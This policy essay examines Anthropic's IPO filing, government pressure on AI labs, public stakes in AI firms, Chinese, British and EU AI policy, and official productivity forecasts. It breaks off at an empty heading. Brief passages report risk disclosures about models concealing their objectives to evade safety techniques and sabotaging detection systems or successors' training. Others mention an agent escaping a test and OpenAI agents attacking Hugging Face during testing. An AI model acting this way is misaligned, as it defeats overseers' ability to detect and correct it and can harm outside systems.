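According to newmoney, five private customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. They paid roughly $1.7 billion each on average, about five times the most that all government agencies combined could have paid. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to agree when one of these customers asks for a change to Claude, whereas the Pentagon had no comparable purchasing power when it asked for its "all lawful uses" clause.

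Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes to users' dislike of several Claude models, problems with how Fable retains data, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. These ordinary commercial problems probably affected Anthropic's plans more than most official statements about national security did.

The computing contracts create a less obvious pressure. Most of the cloud agreements are noncancelable, and Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it held back a new model for three months because of a safety problem, about $17 billion in payments would come due during the delay, based on the average for the coming year. Its existing models would still bring in revenue, but less if customers switched to a rival's newer model.

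Amodei addressed this on the day of the listing, in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, said that the company would bend to neither business nor political pressure, and argued that the new money strengthened its resolve. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the offering and can afford a long delay, and the founders' voting share stops outside shareholders from forcing a launch. However, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei's statement concerns a model the company thinks is unsafe and the prospectus concerns the general speed of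 development, but both would be tested if a competitor were about to match an unsafe model.

### The state as a danger to the business

In the risk factors, Anthropic describes the US government mostly as a risk to the company. It cites the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, the president's order to federal agencies and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and warns that similar actions could follow. It says the dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation whatever the courts decide. Nolan reports that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The political risks she highlights also include "possible nationalization".

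*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a broader warning that Anthropic's positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The filing doesn't name Trump, who in September had mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel". Anthropic adds that it has supported political groups and expects to continue. The filing also lists the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, the White House's framework for reviewing models before release, and the chance that antitrust officials will examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

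In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The warning is unusually specific, but nothing in the filing shows that officials have started any such action. Still, a lab that depends on foreign researchers is vulnerable to it in a way that money can't fix, and the government could act without any law about AI.

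Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* compares Anthropic's warning with the prospectus SpaceX issued before its own share sale in June. SpaceX called strong relationships with US agencies critical to its business, as a supplier normally would of a big customer. It launches satellites and astronauts for the government, and the worst outcome it describes is that the government stops buying. Anthropic has little government business to lose, so its warning is mainly about losing business from other customers.

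MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports Anthropic's estimate that it could lose billions of dollars. That is many times what federal agencies pay for Claude, though a large estimate also helped Anthropic's request for urgent relief.

Anthropic's and SpaceX's positions have since become connected, because Anthropic buys computing from SpaceX. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX's filing disclosed an earlier contract under which Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month. The agreements Anthropic has made since May raise that to $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. In February, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, that ban would have covered SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and so most of Anthropic's computing power. If Lin had let it stand, the Pentagon could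 have stopped Anthropic from training models without acting against the company directly. A new ban would also take a large customer away from SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's most important suppliers, and that may protect Anthropic better than any of its contract terms.

Investors had reason to expect some of this. In June, when the export restrictions were in force, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone investing in these companies should have expected government intervention, because the companies were spending trillions to build something powerful enough to scare people. Five months later, the shares still sold above the planned price.

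### Existential risk, in the language of a prospectus

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

The more detailed warnings are about Anthropic losing control of the models it uses internally. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could therefore weaken the systems meant to detect it, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able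 to measure whether they are aligned. This disclosure is more credible than the general statement about humanity because a company has little commercial reason to volunteer it.

thezvi still thinks the prospectus plays the danger down. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine, because it wants to seem like a company with a great mission and also like a normal one. Chakravorti objects from another direction. He writes that Anthropic tells investors a great deal about what they might lose and says little about the risks to everyone else, and he calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The law asks only for the first. A reader can learn from the filing how a bioweapons attack that used Claude might affect the share price, but no rule obliges Anthropic to explain how the rest of the country should prepare for one.

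The two audiences share an interest in insurance. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the company would pay what it could, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited reactor owners' liability for accidents and, in return, set up a scheme to compensate victims. AI has no such scheme, so the public bears the risk of extreme losses without having agreed to it or receiving anything in exchange.

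### Should the public own a share?

In June 2026, talks took place about the federal government holding shares in AI firms. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil revenue. One argument for making the state an investor is that citizens would get part of the gains from a technology that may take their jobs and whose worst accidents they would have to pay for.

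A 10% stake in Anthropic was worth about $110 billion at the offering price, or only about $320 for each American. It would pay nothing at first, since the company only breaks even, and its value would depend on a share price that rose by a third overnight. Congress would have to fund the purchase or require the companies to hand over shares, which they would probably challenge in court. Many Americans will also own a little of Anthropic without any new law, because it could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy it. But people with no savings own no index funds, and they may need the compensation most.

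Owning shares also does not guarantee control. If the government bought every share of Anthropic on the public market, it still could not outvote the founders' single special share or choose a majority of the board. In 2025, the government took about a tenth of Intel, the chipmaker, and agreed not to take a board seat. The same year, it took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A stake like the one in Intel would give the government part of the profits from frontier AI. A golden share in a lab could give it power over model releases for almost no money, and would be much closer to what Hegseth wanted from Anthropic.

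A government that owned shares in an AI company would have a conflict of interest if it also supervised that company. If the government had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June, the officials who ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 would have reduced the value of a public asset. They might have hesitated, even if the danger was real. Officials might also treat a lab the state partly owns more gently than its competitors. Equal stakes in every lab would remove that favoritism but make officials more reluctant to impose restrictions, because any slowdown would then cost the fund money.

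Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objects that such stakes would damage trust abroad. A foreign bank or ministry that uses Claude has to believe that the US government will not read its data or switch off the service. American officials raise the same concerns about Chinese companies with links to Beijing, and they would find it harder to make that case if the US government itself owned stakes in AI companies.

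His objection is sound, although part of the damage has already happened. In June the Commerce Department, which owned no shares in Anthropic, ordered it to cut off all foreigners. A cautious foreign buyer would care more about what American law allows officials to do than about who owns the shares. A stake would add a motive, because the government would profit directly from keeping foreign customers dependent on American models. A fund with no votes, run at arm's length from the White House, would worry foreign buyers less than a golden share, though they would have to trust a later president not to interfere with it.

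### What investors say about China

Venture investors invoke China openly, and their conclusions tend to match their investments. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, and argued that American companies should be free to build as fast as they can and that open models should spread freely. His firm later backed Mistral, a French lab that publishes model weights. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, challenged him on social media in March 2024. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, and described AI as part of an economic war with China that the United States had to win. Neither man suggested that the state should own the labs, but they disagreed about whether publishing weights helps China.

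Buyers of listed shares seem to care much less about the subject. The analysts and investors whom Khaleej Times and The Tech Portal cite in their coverage of Anthropic's listing were concerned with its cash, its growth and the industry's debts. Morningstar valued the shares at $92, and Melius Research expected them to reach $155 within two years. Anthropic itself says authoritarian governments might use AI for mass surveillance, and it commits to working with free societies to prevent this. That supports its case for export controls but gives shareholders no particular reason to expect higher profits.

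Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of frontier AI by 2028. The Constitution would entitle Anthropic's shareholders to compensation for any property the government seized, but not for profits they had merely hoped to make. Few people would pay $83 a share, let alone $111.50, if they thought such a takeover likely, so investors paying these prices have either dismissed the idea of a national-security project or not considered it.

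## How China, Britain and the European Union describe frontier AI

American arguments for a national-security project depend heavily on what China is trying to do. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to compete for superintelligence. The US-China commission thought the two countries were level and wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI. But China's published plans are mostly about using AI in factories, public services and phones. Britain and the European Union, by contrast, have to make policy for a technology that mainly American companies control.

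### China's plans for using AI

China's main plan is "AI Plus", which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released in August 2025. Under the plan, new smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and China should have fully entered an age of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. None of these targets concerns how capable the best Chinese model is. Officials might meet them fairly easily if phone makers added assistants to new phones, even if few factories changed how they worked.

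Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities* (2025) lists the areas in which officials must promote AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. A follow-up plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", a way for the state to direct an industry without owning it.

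This commercial language may also describe a strategy for national power. USSC's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of China's 2017 plan for AI leadership by 2030. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, rather than by inventing it first. If he is right, AI Plus could do more for China's position than a crash programme would.

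The Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, appear to treat AI as both a commercial race and a national-security project. In the recommendations, issued in October 2025, the party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus and told the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's use in industry. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and other technologies, and for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

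China describes AI differently when addressing foreigners. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The 13-point plan supports cross-border open-source communities, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. It mentions neither AGI nor military use, but that is weak evidence of China's aims, since a government is unlikely to announce a weapons programme at an international conference. Some points also serve Chinese interests. China is subject to American chip controls, so it gains if others "reduce and remove technology barriers", and the plan promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

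In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a further plan for international cooperation, whose eight areas include computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). At the conference where officials released the plan, Xi Jinping said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Countries that build on free Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese technology, much as Sacks hoped the world would run on American technology.

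### Military use and state direction

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have planned for "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019, when the term appeared in a defence white paper. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many private firms and universities among the suppliers, alongside traditional state-owned arms makers.

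The PLA can also use foreign models without buying anything. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had little chance of enforcing it against a foreign army that had downloaded the weights.

This evidence shows that the Chinese state buys AI for its military, not that it is running a state AGI project. The Pentagon also buys AI from private companies, and a drone that recognises tanks does not need a frontier model. The Chinese state probably has better access to its suppliers than the Pentagon has. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab suing the defence ministry over contract terms, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

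Evidence of state direction is stronger. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China should apply its "whole-nation system" to AI, in which the state coordinates companies, universities and funding to develop a technology. He also wanted AI work to focus on applications. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes that the policy emphasises the role of state capital while encouraging long-term private investment.

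Chinese officials have more formal power over the release of AI than American officials do. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The rules require the output to uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public. The system therefore lets officials block a chatbot over its politics, but it does little to regulate a dangerous model that stays inside a laboratory. By contrast, the American review of June 2026 covers hacking ability but is voluntary.

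The state also holds small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board. But much of the funding for AI is still private. State investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and a month later Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

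### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst and a former CIA official, believes China is pursuing AGI by a route Americans tend to overlook. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), he and two colleagues describe how Wuhan is introducing "embodied" AI, which learns from the physical world as well as from text, into production, commerce and the supervision of society. They think this AI will become more capable as it gathers real-world data, and could eventually lead to AGI. Their evidence comes mainly from the projects and statements of Chinese research institutes. Their account is consistent with AI Plus, which supports research into several approaches to AI.

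Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote a 2018 warning about race rhetoric, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He gives more weight to official policy and to where resources go, and finds an emphasis on practical applications.

Ó hÉigeartaigh can therefore cite the adoption target as a sign that Beijing has other priorities, while Hannas can cite the same target as a way of collecting the data that AGI needs. Hannas's interpretation is difficult to disprove because almost any widespread use of AI produces data. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence would not reveal a programme that the government had kept secret.

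Other evidence is mixed. The Politburo said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing AGI, though it gave no timetable and mentioned preventing risks in the same passage. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu now discuss AGI publicly, according to Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their statements show that the companies want to build AGI, but American labs had the same ambition for years without a government project behind them.

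China's chip purchases may be more informative. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would probably buy every good chip it could. Building a domestic industry makes more sense for a longer contest. However, Bessent was defending American chip policy, and Beijing may also distrust a supplier that Washington can cut off.

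On the whole, the public evidence fits a China that wants broad strength in AI and independence from American suppliers better than it fits a crash programme for AGI. That could change quickly. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Hannas's case would be much stronger if Beijing assigned most of its best chips to a single lab or told DeepSeek to stop publishing its weights.

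### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States held their last official AI talks under Biden in May 2024, Xiao writes. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first session took place in September within the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, chaired it, so the dialogue about dangerous AI began under officials who mainly handled tariffs rather than under military or intelligence chiefs.

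During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred only to "a dialogue on artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but this falls short of adopting the term. Two days later, a ministry spokesman still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

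The difference could matter in a crisis, for example if an American official used the channel to report a "super intelligence incident" after an ordinary chatbot had leaked data.

The agreement also leaves important details open. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States had no such reporting system when the channel was announced, and the Super Intelligence Force did not take up the task until October.

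A warning is most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. If an American agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. But Beijing might doubt the explanation, because a government that had attacked deliberately could also claim an accident. Including more technical detail makes the warning more credible but also reveals more about the sender's models.

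*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he also expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, likewise proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before releasing a system. Exchanging testing practices may be easier than sharing information about incidents, because each side can explain its methods without admitting that anything has gone wrong.

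Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" operations, which would leave out much ordinary combat. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but much less firm. It is also surprising, because nine months earlier the Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's contractual limit on weapons that attack without human involvement.

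Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres rented by Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. By China's account of the meeting, the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI. They may have been able to do so because a hotline does not reduce either country's capability, whereas chip controls affect who leads.

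United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed another session for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session went ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Britain changes a name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced closer work with defence scientists and a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse.

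The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It had tested models for biological and cyber dangers from the start, and it kept studying whether humans could lose control of advanced AI, which is a safety problem in the older sense. Most of the work it dropped concerned social harms. A biased recruitment tool, which may injure many people without threatening the state, became less likely to receive its attention.

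The institute also did not gain the powers one might expect of a security agency. No law requires labs to submit models for testing, and the institute cannot stop a release. It depends on labs granting access, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5. It can offer labs skilled testers and some credibility with customers, but a lab that objects to its findings can ignore them.

Kyle presented the new name as part of an economic growth policy. The government headed its press release "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change", and on the same day Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The institute's parent department was therefore trying to attract a lab as a supplier while also testing its models. These aims can support each other, since public bodies are more likely to adopt AI that someone independent has tested,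 but they conflict if a bad result would embarrass a partner that ministers want.

The growth policy dates from a month earlier. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, which said it would take forward all 50 of his recommendations. They include "AI growth zones", where data centres get faster planning permission and power connections, and a twentyfold increase in public research computing by 2030. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and also recommended continued support for the safety institute.

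His proposal for a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private companies to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI, comes closer to a national-security project. But Britain's best-known frontier lab, Google DeepMind, has belonged to an American company since 2014, before the National Security and Investment Act 2021 gave the government power to block foreign takeovers of AI companies. A research supercomputer and some investments in start-ups might help Britain keep the next such company, though they would not give it control of the models that its ministries already use.

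### The European Union regulates a product

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption reflects the limits of EU power more than any judgement about AI, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state and the act rests mainly on the power to make rules for the single market. France could build a military model without the EU's permission, and its armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement with Mistral.

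Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still make the civilian version comply, so it cannot escape the act by finding one defence customer. This is the usual arrangement at frontier labs, whose military products are variants of commercial ones.

For most systems, the EU's AI Act works like other European product law. A company that wants to sell an AI system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, must assess the system's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the act's requirements. Frontier models have separate rules. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of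 its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers are stronger than those of Britain's institute and clearer than those the US Commerce Department used against Fable 5. But because the act regulates products, it offers the least protection before a model goes on the market. It exempts much of the research and testing done at that stage, and a model that a lab uses only internally may fall outside some of its duties. Testing can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A government that wanted to keep its most powerful model secret would also have no reason to put it on the market.

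In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission shifted its focus from regulating AI to building it, and cited technological sovereignty as a reason. It planned 13 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers, and up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories from public and private sources. That is less than 3% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so the programme is unlikely to help Europe catch up with them.

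The case for sovereignty still became stronger in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 on security grounds and European customers lost a commercial service without any say in the decision. A European data centre would not have restored the service, because Anthropic controls the model, and most of the centre's chips would probably come from Nvidia. But public computing would help European labs train alternatives, which customers could switch to if the US restricted a model again.

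The table applies the five tests to each case. Where practice varies, it gives the usual arrangement.

| Test | China | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mainly companies and investors, with help from state funds | Mainly companies, many of them foreign; taxpayers fund testing and research computers | Mainly companies; taxpayers share the cost of AI factories and gigafactories |
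| Who owns the system? | Companies, some with small state stakes; many publish their weights | Companies; the leading lab is American-owned | Companies; public bodies own some of the computers |
| Who decides on release? | Companies, but officials can block services for the public | Companies | Companies, but the Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| Who may know the details? | Regulators see filings, anyone can study published weights, and military work is secret | The institute, where a lab agrees | The Commission can demand information; the public gets a summary of the training data |
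| Who answers for harm? | The company, to regulators and courts | The company, under general law | The company, under the AI Act and liability law; member states answer for military use |

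## Official plans compared with expert forecasts

China's AI Plus policy has targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and the European Union has set deadlines for companies to meet new legal duties. None of these dates depends on when someone builds AGI. The common complaint that governments are planning for slower AI progress than experts expect is hard to test, because official plans mostly contain growth rates, budgets and deadlines, while forecasters usually predict when machines will be able to do particular kinds of work.

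### What officials have put in writing

The most precise official figures come from economists who forecast the public finances. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this for the US Congress. Its baseline projects the budget and the economy over ten years, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay the same (CBO, 2026). The February 2026 baseline was the first with a specific assumption about AI, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese digest of a CSIS article. The White House makes its own projections, which American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics* contrasts with CBO's. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts independently of ministers, most recently in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). Economists at the San Francisco Fed, one of America's regional central banks, give their view in *FedViews* (2026).

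Other documents contain deadlines or scenarios instead of growth rates. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* summarises its duties. The EU postponed part of its AI Act in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Britain's Government Office for Science wrote scenarios for 2030 before the country's 2023 AI safety summit.

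| Document | Date | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | February 2026 | AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2036 |
| White House *Economic Report of the President* | 2026 | Productivity grows by 2.9% a year for ten years, from all causes |
| San Francisco Fed commentary | 3 September 2026 | Trend economic growth of 2% a year, with no separate figure for AI |
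| OBR outlook | 28 October 2026 | AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term |
| US defence authorisation act, Section 1535 | 18 December 2025 | The Pentagon's committee reports to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | In force 27 July 2026 | High-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| British Government Office for Science, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | October 2023 | Five scenarios for 2030, with no probabilities |

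### Why the economic figures are small

CBO's assumption is about total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by more workers, better skills or more equipment. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner note that it applies to the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy. With an extra 0.1 points a year, those businesses would produce about 1% more in 2036 with the same labour and capital. That is a modest gain given that four companies planned to spend the equivalent of 2.3% of American output on AI in 2026 alone.

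The agency's reason is that businesses are slow to reorganise. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO's view that firms typically take years to build such technologies into their processes, so the effects are "gradual". The passage is about generative AI applications "currently in production", so CBO was mainly estimating how quickly today's tools will spread, not how capable the tools of 2030 will be. It conceded that AI might speed up the invention of new products, or might only keep technological progress at the pace of the past two decades. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise says that earlier transformational technologies took time to have their full effect. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their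 buildings around the motors.

The OBR's figure is twice as large and makes up almost a fifth of the 1.1% productivity growth it expects in 2031. The comparison is rough because the two agencies define productivity differently, and the OBR calls the scale and timing of any AI effect highly uncertain. In September 2026 only 30% of British businesses said they used at least one kind of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6% between late 2024 and mid-2026, faster than before the pandemic. But growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less, and almost stopped in finance, which ought to use AI heavily.

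In September, British statisticians changed how they count working hours and raised their estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The revision is three times the boost the OBR assumes AI will provide, which shows how uncertain even past productivity growth is.

Some economists think the official assumptions are too optimistic. In the CSIS article, Philip Luck asks why American labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013 to 2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022. According to Huxiu, he found that it had risen most where firms had kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later reduced the surplus. None of six measures of AI use across industries had a statistically significant effect. He also cites a San Francisco Fed estimate, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, that total factor productivity grew by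 just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by 2.5%.

Four Federal Reserve Board economists reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The San Francisco Fed leaves open whether the recent gains reflect lasting benefits from AI or a temporary boost from investment. All this evidence covers only the past, so it can't rule out a large effect that begins in 2028. It does show that official forecasters have not overlooked an AI boom already visible in the statistics.

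Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, told Columbia Gorge News that if he were writing a forecast now, he would assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does. But he added that "I don't think anybody can know" how large it will be.

The White House is much more optimistic about growth than CBO. It expects the economy to grow by 3% a year over the next decade, nearly all of it from productivity, whereas CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows average growth of 1.8% from 2027. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reported that the administration's 2.9% for productivity is higher than the 2.5% in a Yale Budget Lab AI scenario, which is based on forecasts by economists, technologists and others. The administration may be counting on tax cuts and deregulation as well as AI, so its figure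 is not an AI forecast. Still, a claim that the government is planning for slow progress needs to specify which part of the government it means.

### Defence, regulation and scenarios

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is the clearest sign that American defence planners have to consider AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described it as a panel of top leaders who would examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. Congress told the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet every quarter.

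According to ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the provision, the committee must analyse how and when AGI might develop, assess how close rivals are to it, and map the threats from hostile use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who study AI law, add that senior officials will use the committee to form the Pentagon's policy on evaluating and governing such systems. An earlier Senate bill would have created an "AGI Steering Committee" and asked for strategies to counter an enemy's AGI. Lawmakers later chose a broader name, but the committee's work still covers AGI.

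Congress did not tell the Pentagon to assume any date for AGI, so the act, unlike a growth forecast, makes no prediction that could prove too slow or too fast. Its timetable can still be slow. The act was signed more than 13 months before the report's deadline, and frontier labs released several generations of models in that time.

The EU's dates are also not forecasts. Under the original law, most duties for high-risk AI would have begun in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Legislators postponed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. They kept the earlier start date for the separate rules on frontier models. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast European officials expect AI to improve, but it means employers may be screening job applicants with much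 more capable software by the time the duties begin.

Britain's scenarios come closest to planning for AGI in public. In one of the five, a big lab launches a service it calls AGI before 2030, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, progress disappoints and companies struggle to find uses for the technology. Ministers can use the scenarios to test a policy against several futures without choosing one, whereas the OBR has to commit to a single forecast, which is 0.2 points.

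### The forecasters and their questions

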